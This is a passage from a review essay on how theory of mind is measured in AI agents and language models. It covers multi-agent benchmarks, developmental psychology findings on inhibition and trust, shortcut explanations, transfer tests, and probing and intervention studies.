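| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
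| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard tasks, the fair comparison is 5.2% against 45.0% for single attempts, or 0.0% against 16.4% for success in all three. Both gaps are still large. But a model that completes 5% of tasks per attempt would very rarely complete the same task in all three attempts unless a few tasks were much easier than the rest, so the 0.0% tells us little beyond the 5.2%. The scores also move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that each model attempted about 40 tasks per set rather than the full 150. Zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

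On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average, and five of the seven models did at least as well at completing tasks as at answering questions. The difference between the two sets comes from how Juneja and colleagues produced them. An AI coding agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and current models had failed to complete 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard one. This selects for tasks that models can't complete, but not for difficult belief questions, so it tends to create a gap. This selection doesn't explain why the average on belief questions more than doubled. The questions in the hard set may be easier.

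Runs for Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were incomplete, and missing attempts counted as failures, so their scores are less reliable. All seven models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer generations have since come out, so the zero result doesn't establish a limit on current models.

### Belief, planning or communication

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. In one, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but worked on its own jobs for 15 turns without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a partner guessed cabinet 40 and had the frame put there. In another, an agent twice tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, and sent unimportant information to the one it could.

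These stories have several possible explanations. The agent with the cabinet number may not have realized that its partners lacked it, which would be a failure of belief tracking. Or it may have realized this but put its own jobs first, which would be a failure of planning. The agent that messaged the wrong partner seems to have lost track of who could receive its messages, a failure of communication.

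In eight of the 40 cases, an agent did something useful but didn't tell the teammate who needed to know. In the main example, an agent opened a fridge and never mentioned it. Under the scoring rule, that silence alone couldn't make the task fail, because the fridge was open. The same agent was still looking for a bottle two turns before everyone stopped, so the missing bottle may be why the task failed.

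The belief questions come at the end of the episode, so an agent that answers correctly may have learned the answer too late to act on it. Asking copies of the agent the same questions just before each important decision, without affecting the original, would show what it could have stated at the time. Lucky guesses may also account for part of the 45.0%, because some questions, such as whether a partner thinks the fridge is open, have only two likely answers.

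The trial runs with all secrets revealed rule out physical difficulty, but they remove the need for both belief tracking and communication. Two further conditions could separate the two. In one, each agent would receive an up-to-date list of what its partners know, like the true table in SymmToM, with the secrets and message limits unchanged. If agents still failed, belief tracking wouldn't be the main problem. In the other, agents could send unlimited messages. If they then succeeded, the difficulty would lie in choosing what to say and to whom. If they failed in both conditions, planning would be the most likely cause.

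### When modeling others pays

Even a perfect model of other agents' minds doesn't help in a task that can be solved without one. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) used simulated agents with a built-in level of reasoning to study when such a model helps. A zero-order agent learns from experience which of its offers succeed. A first-order agent puts itself in the others' positions and works out what they would do. A higher-order agent also considers that the others may be reasoning about it in the same way.

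The agents play Colored Trails, a bargaining game on a board of 5 × 5 colored tiles. Each of the three players has a goal tile and four colored chips, and gives up a chip of the matching color to step onto a tile. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused chip, and loses 10 for each tile short of the goal. Two players simultaneously offer the third a trade, and the third accepts the better offer or rejects both.

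In an example from de Weerd and colleagues, a player offers to exchange all four of its chips for all four of the responder's. The trade would raise the player's score from −15 to 50 and the responder's from −5 to 55. An agent that had learned only that responders like to gain chips would have no reason to expect the responder to accept, since the responder would end up with the same number. An agent that considers the responder's goal can infer that the new colors would let the responder reach it.

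De Weerd and colleagues varied how much changed between games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, reasoning about others brought little benefit, because a zero-order agent could learn from repetition which offers worked. When more features changed, zero-order agents found it harder to predict the others, and agents with theory of mind gained an advantage. On a new board with new goals, the result of the last game is little help in choosing an offer, but the responder still wants to reach its goal.

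This result concerns agents that already have the ability, but it suggests why trained agents may not acquire it. The food-competition agents that Labash and colleagues trained had probably encountered almost every possible arrangement before the test, like a bargainer on a board that never changes, so they had little to gain from a general understanding of what the other agent could see.

Riemer and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a task rewards adapting to a partner. They take the best strategy against one partner, use it against another drawn at random, and calculate the regret. In rock, paper, scissors with partners that each repeat one move, the strategy "always paper" has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, an average of 1 per round. If the average is zero, the same strategy works against everyone and the task can't show whether an agent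 adapts.

The table-based learner shows that a task can pass this check without requiring reasoning about beliefs. To test for that requirement, a tester can compare agents that receive the others' true beliefs with agents that receive no information about them, while giving both the same memory of their own experience. SymmToM includes a rough version of this comparison. In its smallest setting, agents given the others' true beliefs averaged 42 points and agents with no memory averaged 40, so reward in that setting provides almost no evidence about whether an agent models what others know.

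## When waiting depends on other agents

Some tasks reward both showing restraint and correctly understanding another agent. An agent could score low because it fails at either, and sometimes the low-scoring choice is the right one.

### Restraint in belief tests

Competitive feeding tests restraint as well as perspective taking. In the gridworld version by Labash and colleagues, an agent could work out exactly what the dominant agent sees and still fail by going for the food. Psychologists call this kind of restraint inhibition, the suppression of a response that comes readily. It differs from delayed gratification because holding back doesn't earn the agent a larger reward later.

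False-belief tests require inhibition too. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025) explain in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* that a child must keep in mind both where the object is and where the character thinks it is, then suppress the answer that matches the child's own knowledge.

*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of almost 10,000 children aged three to six. False-belief scores correlated at 0.38 with executive function, a group of skills that includes inhibition, working memory and switching between tasks. Executive function therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in false-belief scores. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not vice versa.

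*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes two explanations for this link. Children may need inhibition to express what they already understand about beliefs, in which case the test underestimates those who fail. Or they may need to set aside their own view before they can learn to reason about anyone else's, in which case those who fail lack the ability. The order in which the skills develop fits the second explanation, though Devine and Hughes favor a mixture of the two.

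Understanding false beliefs seems to be linked to the inhibition used in conflict tasks, rather than the kind the marshmallow test measures. Bellagamba, Addessi and colleagues (2015), in *False belief understanding and "cool" inhibitory control*, showed 101 children a sweets box that held a pencil and asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would think it contained. In a conflict task, the children had to say "blue" to a red card and "red" to a blue one. In two waiting tasks, they had to leave a music box alone for three minutes, or choose between a little food now and more after 80 seconds.

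Only the conflict task was related to false-belief scores, with a correlation of 0.27 after controlling for age and vocabulary. The music-box task included 98 children, so a correlation of that size would probably have shown up. The food choice is less informative because each version had only about 20 children. The conflict task wasn't related to either waiting task, so a marshmallow test would be a poor control for a belief test.

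Inhibition doesn't fully explain false-belief scores, either. De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children for several months. Inhibition affected false-belief scores at the start, but by the end the largest direct contribution came from understanding sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if she didn't bake it. In *The roles of language and executive function*, Li and Leung (2024) tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that language predicted false-belief scores after controlling for age and executive function. For non-verbal tests, which are closer to gridworlds, *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports mixed findings on whether inhibition matters.

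### A control for restraint in a gridworld

Although a newly trained policy has no appetite, it can learn a habit of choosing the large treat. In Standoff, that is always the right choice when there is no rival, so a model trained on many such trials may keep making it when a rival is present.

Psychologists can test restraint without involving anyone's beliefs. In the reverse-reward task, a child has to point to the smaller pile of sweets to receive the larger one, which three-year-olds find difficult and four-year-olds can do. A gridworld could have a lamp that marks the box the rival will take, so that the player has nothing to infer. To remove the need for restraint instead, a researcher could use a red and a blue treat that are worth the same to the player, with a rival that prefers red. Combining the two changes gives four conditions, and the table lists what each one requires:

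| | A lamp marks the rival's box | The player must infer the rival's box |
|---|---|---|
| The treat to avoid is worth more | restraint | restraint and inference |
| Both treats are worth the same | neither | inference |

An agent that fails throughout the top row probably has a problem with restraint, and one that fails throughout the right-hand column probably can't predict where the rival will go. If it fails only when the task requires both restraint and prediction, it may have trouble combining them. If it fails in all four conditions, it may have a more basic problem, such as with navigation.

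Michelson and colleagues describe another variant, by Leslie and Polizzi, in which Sally wants to look in a container that does *not* hold the ball. As in the usual story, she wrongly thinks the ball is in the basket, so she would go to the box. A subject that always picks the ball's true location fails the ordinary test but passes this one, while a subject that assumes Sally knows where the ball is fails both. Giving an agent both versions would help distinguish attraction to the ball from a failure to track Sally's belief.

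### Trust in waiting tests

A child in the marshmallow test has to rely on the adult to come back with the second treat. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, tested how much this matters with 28 children, whose average age was four and a half. Before the marshmallow test, a researcher asked each child to wait for better art supplies than the worn crayons on the table, and later for better stickers. For half of the children, she brought what she had promised. For the others, she came back both times with only an apology.

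*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* reports a larger follow-up with a third group. In that group, the adult said she was saving the best supplies for herself, but came back with another set the child could use.

| Experiment | What the adult had done | Children | Average wait (min:s) | Waited all 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept her promises | 14 | 12:02 | 9 |
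| Original | brought nothing | 14 | 3:02 | 1 |
| Follow-up | kept her promises | 25 | 12:14 | 18 |
| Follow-up | brought nothing | 25 | 8:55 | 10 |
| Follow-up | kept the best for herself | 25 | 6:34 | 7 |

The effect of broken promises was much smaller in the follow-up, but still clear. Mood is unlikely to explain the effect, because neither experiment found a difference in mood between the groups.

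Waiting is sensible only if the larger reward is likely enough to come. If we ignore the delay, a child should give up one marshmallow now to wait for two only if the chance of getting the second is above 50%. For an agent facing the same choice with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 19-step wait, the chance has to be above about 61%, so taking the small reward when the larger one arrives half the time isn't a sign of impatience.

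Uncertainty about timing can also make it sensible to start waiting and then stop. Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013) reports this argument by McGuire and Kable. Suppose a child thinks there is an 80% chance that the adult will return within five minutes, and a 20% chance that she won't return at all. At first, waiting is worth 1.6 marshmallows on average. If she hasn't returned after five minutes, waiting longer is worth nothing, so the child should eat, though an observer could easily mistake this for a lapse of willpower.

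These experiments don't show that children need theory of mind to decide whether to wait. A child could learn that this adult's offers fail, as one learns that a vending machine is broken. The third group in the follow-up is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because those children waited no longer than the ones who got nothing, even though the adult had brought them something each time. But they may have counted second-best supplies as a failure. To test an artificial agent, a researcher could compare a partner that sometimes fails to deliver with a dispenser that fails equally often. If the agent waits equally long for both, a record of past deliveries is enough to explain its behavior.

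In the joint marshmallow test in *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, two children each have a treat, and they get a second one only if neither eats for ten minutes. One of them is working with the experimenters, and either promises not to eat or says that he might eat. A child who eats early may be impatient, or may expect the partner to give in. Telling the child that the partner has already finished waiting would remove the second explanation. That explanation doesn't apply to the language-model agents that saw their peers' choices, because their reward didn't depend on those choices.

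### Gifts that nobody returns

Reciprocity delays the reward further, because an agent that gives something away benefits only if others later do the same. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a gridworld based on Manitokan, effigies where Plains Indigenous peoples left spare goods for other travelers. Four agents live on a 30 × 30 board with a different kind of berry in each quarter and a place for sharing in the middle. At the end of an episode, each agent receives a reward that grows exponentially with the number of kinds it has collected, and every step carries a small penalty.

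The researchers trained the agents for 7,000 episodes with a version of PPO. The agents held on to their berries for longer and longer until about episode 3,000, while the rate at which they dropped berries fell almost to zero. They mostly collected what was in their own quarter.

This apparently selfish behavior is weak evidence about the agents' patience or theory of mind. The agents hardly explored, and an agent that walked through all four quarters could apparently have collected every kind without help. The first agent to leave a berry in the middle also gets nothing for it unless another agent happens to leave one too, which makes credit assignment very difficult.

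A simpler task from the same laboratory gives agents no incentive to be selfish. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) give two agents a door each but only one key. Opening a door earns its owner a small reward, and both agents get a larger one if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key has to drop it afterward, and it loses no reward by doing so. Each agent sees only the nine tiles around it and can't tell whether its partner dropped the key on purpose.

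Every algorithm tested earned the shared reward less often than random play. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the agents also received their own last action as an input, but no extra information about their partner, those trained with a basic policy-gradient method did much better than random, while the others still failed.

### Leaving the last apple

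In Commons Harvest, a game in the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, none ever grow there again. The game is a social dilemma, meaning each agent has an incentive to act selfishly although all do better if they cooperate.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this and other Melting Pot games to run much faster. They trained agents with independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own view and treats the others as part of the environment. They varied how much each agent counted another agent's reward relative to its own. In Clean Up, the second game in the table, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward.

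| Weight on another agent's reward | Return in Commons Harvest: Open | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 | 420 | 970 |

When the Harvest agents shared all their rewards, they left about 24 apples on the map on average, compared with about one when each agent learned only from its own reward. They learned this restraint without any component for predicting what a partner would do, see or believe. But the researchers had changed the incentives, so the agents no longer faced much of a dilemma. Full sharing worked less well in Clean Up, probably because an agent that shares rewards has more trouble telling which ones its own actions caused. The Clean Up results also varied widely between runs, so this comparison is less certain.

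Too much restraint can lower an agent's score. Agents trained with the most altruistic setting of another method left about 38 apples but earned only 255 points, because they passed up apples they could safely have eaten.

The agents that stripped the patches weren't necessarily impatient, either. Suppose there are seven agents, and leaving the last apple would bring an agent 3 points later if none of the other six takes it. If each of the other six has a 90% chance of leaving it, the apple survives 53% of the time and leaving it is worth 1.6 points on average. If the chance is 80%, leaving it is worth 0.8 points, and a perfectly patient agent that predicts the others correctly should eat it. Testing each agent alone on the map would show whether it leaves apples when nobody else can take them.

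Agents can also learn restraint without receiving each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that predictor to estimate how well the other agents were doing from what those agents saw and did. In a Commons Harvest game with seven agents, the best version of this method earned twice the total return of plain PPO, and its agents ate their apples four times as late on average.

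This is a little like putting oneself in another's place, but it doesn't involve attributing beliefs. In the main experiments every agent sees the whole map, so none can be wrong about where the apples are. The estimates also affect only training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. One control that rescaled the agent's own reward, using no information about other agents, scored highest in this game on a measure that combines total return with fairness.

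Even apparent reciprocity can come from a very simple learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that a basic reinforcement learner playing repeatedly against itself can learn a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise defects. The learner stores only eight numbers, one for each move after each possible outcome of the last round. The result depends on several assumptions about the set-up, and in simulations the learner didn't reach Pavlov when one of them didn't hold.

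A modified Commons Harvest could test patience and perspective taking together. The agent would share the map with a scripted partner that eats every apple it sees, and walls would hide some patches from the partner. Leaving the last apple in a patch would then yield more apples later only if the patch were hidden. An impatient agent would eat the last apple in every patch, and a patient agent that ignored the partner's view would treat hidden and visible patches alike. An agent that left the last apple only in hidden patches would be using the partner's line of sight to decide when to wait.

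## What passing or failing a test shows

In that modified Commons Harvest, an agent could learn to spare the hidden apples by working out what its partner sees, or by learning over thousands of episodes which side of a wall is safe. Its score would be the same either way. To get from a high score to the claim that an agent attributes perceptions or beliefs to others, a researcher needs four premises:

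1. The agent scored well.
2. No rule that ignores what others see and believe would have scored as well.
3. The agent had not memorized the cases.
4. What the agent does in this test, it will also do elsewhere.

Inferring that an agent has self-control because it waited a long time for a reward is an argument of the same form. The usual rival explanation under premise 2 is that the agent has an ordinary discount factor.

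### Scores that look high

Even premise 1 needs care, because a simple strategy can earn a high score on half of a test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces results from ParaphrasedToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories in varied wording. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief questions, where the character is not mistaken. A program that treated every character as mistaken would score 100% on the false-belief questions and 0% on the true-belief ones. GPT-4o did better on true-belief questions (80.5%) than on false-belief questions (38.5%). Averaged over both kinds, o1-preview scored 68.0% and GPT-4o scored 59.5%, a much smaller gap than on false-belief questions alone.

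Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, used a strict scoring rule to limit passes by chance. Each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and a reversed version of each of the four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, which random guessing between two answers would achieve about once in 256 attempts. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 passed 20%.

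The answer key also has to be right. In one conversation from FANToM, a benchmark about who knows what after people leave and rejoin a chat, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena. The model lost the point, though its answer may be the better one.

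### Shortcuts

Premise 2 is a general form of the behavior-reading objection, and it is hardest to defend for agents trained on a single task. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A programmer who wants a system that plays Go can train it on Go, but no task exercises only theory of mind. Researchers therefore choose tasks that they think people solve by considering other minds. The agent is trained only to earn reward, and in a small, fixed environment it can usually do so with a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives right answers without the ability the researchers want to measure.

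Aru and Labash helped build the gridworld food competition, and they list it among the tasks that agents might solve with a shortcut, in this case by comparing positions and directions. In repeated games, an agent can copy its opponent's last move instead of predicting the next one. Three agents that have to cover three landmarks can divide them up by starting position, without working out what the others intend. Aru and colleagues claim only that the scores can't rule out these shortcuts, not that the agents used them.

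Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended environments with many different tasks. This should make any one shortcut less useful, but it doesn't rule shortcuts out. They concede that even Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, has statistical regularities that an agent could exploit. Agents trained in XLand, a vast collection of cooperative and competitive tasks, learned complex strategies, but Aru and colleagues could not say whether theory of mind was one of them.

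Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, measured how much of the work in three benchmarks a short program can do. They wrote rules for seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell), specifying what must be true before each action and what changes after it. The language model GPT-4o first translates a story into a starting situation and a list of actions. The program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and records where everything is and who has seen or heard what. GPT-4o then answers the question using this record.

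| Accuracy (%) | MMToM-QA (one person acting in a house) | MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) | FANToM (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| With the story translated into actions | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| With the program's record as well | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because their reading and bookkeeping are unreliable, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs. That conclusion depends partly on how theory of mind is defined. The program records who has seen and heard what, which is a large part of knowing what others know, so it did some of the theory of mind as well as the bookkeeping. On MMToM-QA, the program also helped more with questions about people's goals than with questions about their beliefs. It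 raised GPT-4o's score from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions, and from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions.

These results show that seven action rules, an accurate record and a model that can read it are enough for a score near the human one, and that a low score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs. Some errors do still come from reasoning about minds. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining failures and found a faulty record in 13 and a wrong inference from a correct record in 27. In one of the 27, Karen saw some chips in a microwave and left them there, and GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips.

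### Altered stories and current models

Another way to look for shortcuts is to change a familiar story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Tomer Ullman did this in 2023, in reply to an early version of Kosinski's results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the stories, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 didn't recognize that the person would no longer be mistaken. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. The models in that dispute are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

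De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered stories, since Ullman's may be in the training data of later models. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 got most of them right, but only GPT-5 got any credit for the stories with a transparent container, and every model scored zero when an object lay *on* a piece of furniture instead of inside it. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suspect that a reader has to picture the scene to notice this. People should be tested on the same stories before anyone draws strong conclusions from the failure, because adults also get some altered versions wrong.

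*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests 28 language models with a more demanding task, a text game in which characters move objects between containers, leave the room and come back. At the end, the game announces which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the tested model can tell someone something or ask someone a question, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass. It should inform the player if they are a mistaken teammate, and pass if they are an opponent or a teammate who already knows.

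Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, though some newer ones matched the human players at judging what others knew. The best models were nearly perfect on every task when they wrote out their reasoning. Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding either events that changed nobody's knowledge or changes in what a character knew or believed. For the models that had succeeded without written reasoning, the first had small and inconsistent effects, while the second lowered accuracy. A model that matched each story to a remembered plot should have had trouble with both, so this is fairly good evidence that these models were tracking what the characters knew.

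Other recent results are mixed:

- *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. The differences it reports on false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran part of FANToM in 2026 with a rule that every question about a conversation must be right. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for people. Yi and colleagues describe the same human figure as an average over single questions, in which case the gap under the strict rule is smaller.
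- In *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a model has to judge whether a clue gives a character enough reason to change a belief. Tasting almonds in a cappuccino does, but a carton of almond milk standing nearby does not. The best of the tested models, most of them open ones, was right 86% of the time, and the best at naming the new belief was right 75% of the time. Three graduate students scored 94% on both.

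Even on these newer tests, part of the score can come from a shortcut. When Chan and colleagues removed the story and the character's earlier belief, leaving only the clue, accuracy was still above chance. Apparently, the wording of a clue reveals part of the answer.

### What a transfer test adds

A transfer test puts the agent in kinds of situations that were left out of its training. It bears directly on premise 3, because an agent that has only stored the right answer for each training case has no stored answer for the new cases. How much more the test shows depends on how the new cases differ from the training cases.

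In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning to play Overcooked, a game about cooking soup in a shared kitchen. The agent decides whether its partner prepares ingredients or serves soup. Partners differ in how many steps they must pause between actions in each job. The pauses were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the test. Agents trained with many partners gave new partners suitable jobs and delivered more soup than agents trained with only one.

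The agents did transfer what they had learned, but only to conditions close to those in training. Two of the five test values had occurred in training, and 8 lies between two others. Every partner also ran on the same pair of networks, one for each job. The agents had learned to respond to a new speed, but the test can't show how they would treat a fast partner that kept forgetting orders.

A transfer test shows less when its designer has also written the rival's behavior. In Standoff, a script determines which box the rival chooses, based on what it last saw. An agent that has learned this script as a fact about how the other figure moves will predict the rival correctly in every held-out case, because the same script generates them all. An agent that attributes beliefs will make the same predictions, so no case from that script can distinguish the two agents, however unfamiliar the order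 of events. Standoff's transfer results were informative because the models mostly failed, whereas success would have shown only that they had learned the script.

To learn more, a designer has to vary both how rivals come to believe something and what they do about it. Rivals might learn where a treat is by seeing it, hearing it rattle or getting a message, and they might want to get it, avoid it or guard it, which gives nine combinations. An agent could train on five that include every source of information and every goal, then be tested on the other four. Separate rules for each training combination would not help in those four, but an agent that worked out what the rival believed, whatever the source, could use the result for any goal. This turns Whiten's idea of an intervening variable into a transfer test. A skeptic could still describe the agent as combining two learned rules through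 some internal marker, but that marker would function as a representation of the rival's belief.

Premise 4 goes beyond any such test. Aru and colleagues point out that nobody thinks children learn theory of mind by practicing the Sally-Anne test. A child who passes it has learned about other people at home and at play, and the test samples that ability, though narrowly. The same child may still not understand that somebody can feel one way and pretend to feel another. An agent trained only in one gridworld has never acted outside the test, so its score samples nothing broader. Language models act in many other situations, so premise 4 can at least be tested for them, but the results are not reassuring. In EnactToM, they answered questions about beliefs correctly far more often than they completed hard tasks that depended on those beliefs. In Ackerman's game, recent models that acted without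 written reasoning could tell when a teammate lacked information, but did little better than chance at noticing when they lacked it themselves.

### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers can also check premise 2 more directly by looking inside an artificial agent, usually with a probe. They record the network's internal activity in each of many episodes as a list of numbers *h*, and label each list with the fact of interest, such as whether the partner was fast or slow. Training then finds the weights *w* for which the sum *w* · *h* best separates the two labels. If the same weights also separate the labels in episodes not used for training, the activity contains the information in a form that is easy to read. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes such probes as tests of what information is present. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

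A successful probe may not show that an agent models another agent's intentions, because the information can come straight from the input. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports an experiment with three agents and three landmarks. A probe on one agent's first layer predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the agent's observations already contained everything needed for the prediction, and the network had only made it easier to read. The probe also did better than chance from the first time step, before the agents had done much that could reveal an intention. This is consistent with the agents using a shortcut, dividing up the landmarks by starting position.

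Mon-Williams and colleagues provide a better case, because their agents can learn a partner's speed only over time. At the start of an episode, their probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. It was highest in agents that had trained with many partners and could assign them jobs, and much lower in agents that had trained with as many partners but could not influence them. Agents therefore seem to store more about a partner when the information is useful, which is good evidence that the stored speed affects their decisions.

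The same experiment also shows why a probe isn't enough. Agents trained with a single partner came second. Their training never included a partner of a different speed, so it didn't require them to represent speed, but a probe could still partly read it from their activity. A network with memory keeps traces of its past inputs, and those traces vary with the partner's speed.

Changing the information gives stronger evidence that the agent uses it than reading it does. A researcher can push the activity from the pattern for a fast server toward the pattern for a slow one, change nothing else, and see whether the agent moves its partner to another job. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't do this, but Ostrow (2022) did something similar in *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*. That study used reinforcement learning to train an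 agent to play a competitive game against opponents with different strategies. A probe identified the current opponent with 96% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activity from the region for one opponent to the region for another, the agent's reward dropped almost to the level of random play.

The drop in the agent's performance after researchers inserted an opponent's activity pattern shows that this activity matters, but doesn't quite show that it represents the opponent. Pushing a network's activity into an unusual state can make it play worse for many reasons. The evidence would be more specific if the agent started to play well against the opponent whose pattern the researchers had inserted. It would also help to compare the result with a push of the same size in a random direction.

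Sahin and colleagues used such a control in their study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took 22 attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world, and calculated the difference in the heads' average output between stories with and without a mismatch. Adding this difference while the model read other stories moved its preference toward the opposite answer by 20.9 logits more than adding a random change of equal size did. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word, and a gain of 1 multiplies the odds of that word by about 2.7.) Subtracting the difference had the reverse effect. The model therefore uses the signal to choose its answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

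The intervention also suggests that the signal means roughly that a record is out of date, whether the record is a belief, a picture or a copied list. A difference calculated from stories about outdated photographs worked just as well on belief stories, moving the preference by 23.2 logits, and one from Python code moved it by 15.6. On photograph stories, however, the belief signal had 68% of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had 23%, so the three are not identical.

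This kind of intervention would suit the food-competition agents that Labash and colleagues trained. They could use a probe to detect an agent's internal signal for whether the dominant agent saw the food. If a researcher switched that signal on when the dominant agent could not see the food, an agent that relied on the signal should leave the food alone even though it was safe to take. Switching the signal on while the agent explored an empty board would show whether the change also disrupts ordinary movement.

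### What failure shows

A low score shows that an agent lacks an ability only if the agent had everything else the task requires. A reinforcement learning agent may never have explored enough to discover that the rival's view matters. It may be unable to tell a closed gate from an open one, or may have forgotten which was which. In Overcooked, agents that could see only their own tile delivered 9.43 soups per episode when they had a memory and had trained with varied partners. Agents without a memory delivered 1.08. That lower score is very weak evidence about whether such agents could model a partner if they could remember what the partner had done.

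Language models often fail a test because they understand the question differently from the tester. In MuSeToM, the correct answer is "no change" when a clue makes a character less sure without settling the matter. A model that counts lower confidence as a change of belief will be marked wrong, though it may fully understand the character. Children can misread the question too. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a child has to work out what the researcher wants as well as what Sally thinks.

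Models can also fail for lack of restraint, as children can. In Ackerman's game, models that acted without written reasoning were especially bad at holding back, and tended to tell the next player the answer even when that player already knew it or was an opponent. They held back much better once they could reason first, so part of the failure was a habit of giving information. In an example from de Haan and colleagues, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its reasoning turned off, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake had put the toys there, so it could make the inference but didn't do so reliably.

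The best way to find where a model fails is to supply one missing piece at a time. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) did this for the transparent container in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves ice cream or jam. They ran 14 such stories 20 times each on a 2023 version of GPT-4.

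| What the story says | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40 |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27 |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56 |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90 |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so GPT-4 did not fail because it misunderstood the word. Lengthening the story or mentioning the woman's thoughts helped somewhat, but stating that she recognized the contents helped far more. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was missing the common-sense inference that people recognize what they see through a transparent container.

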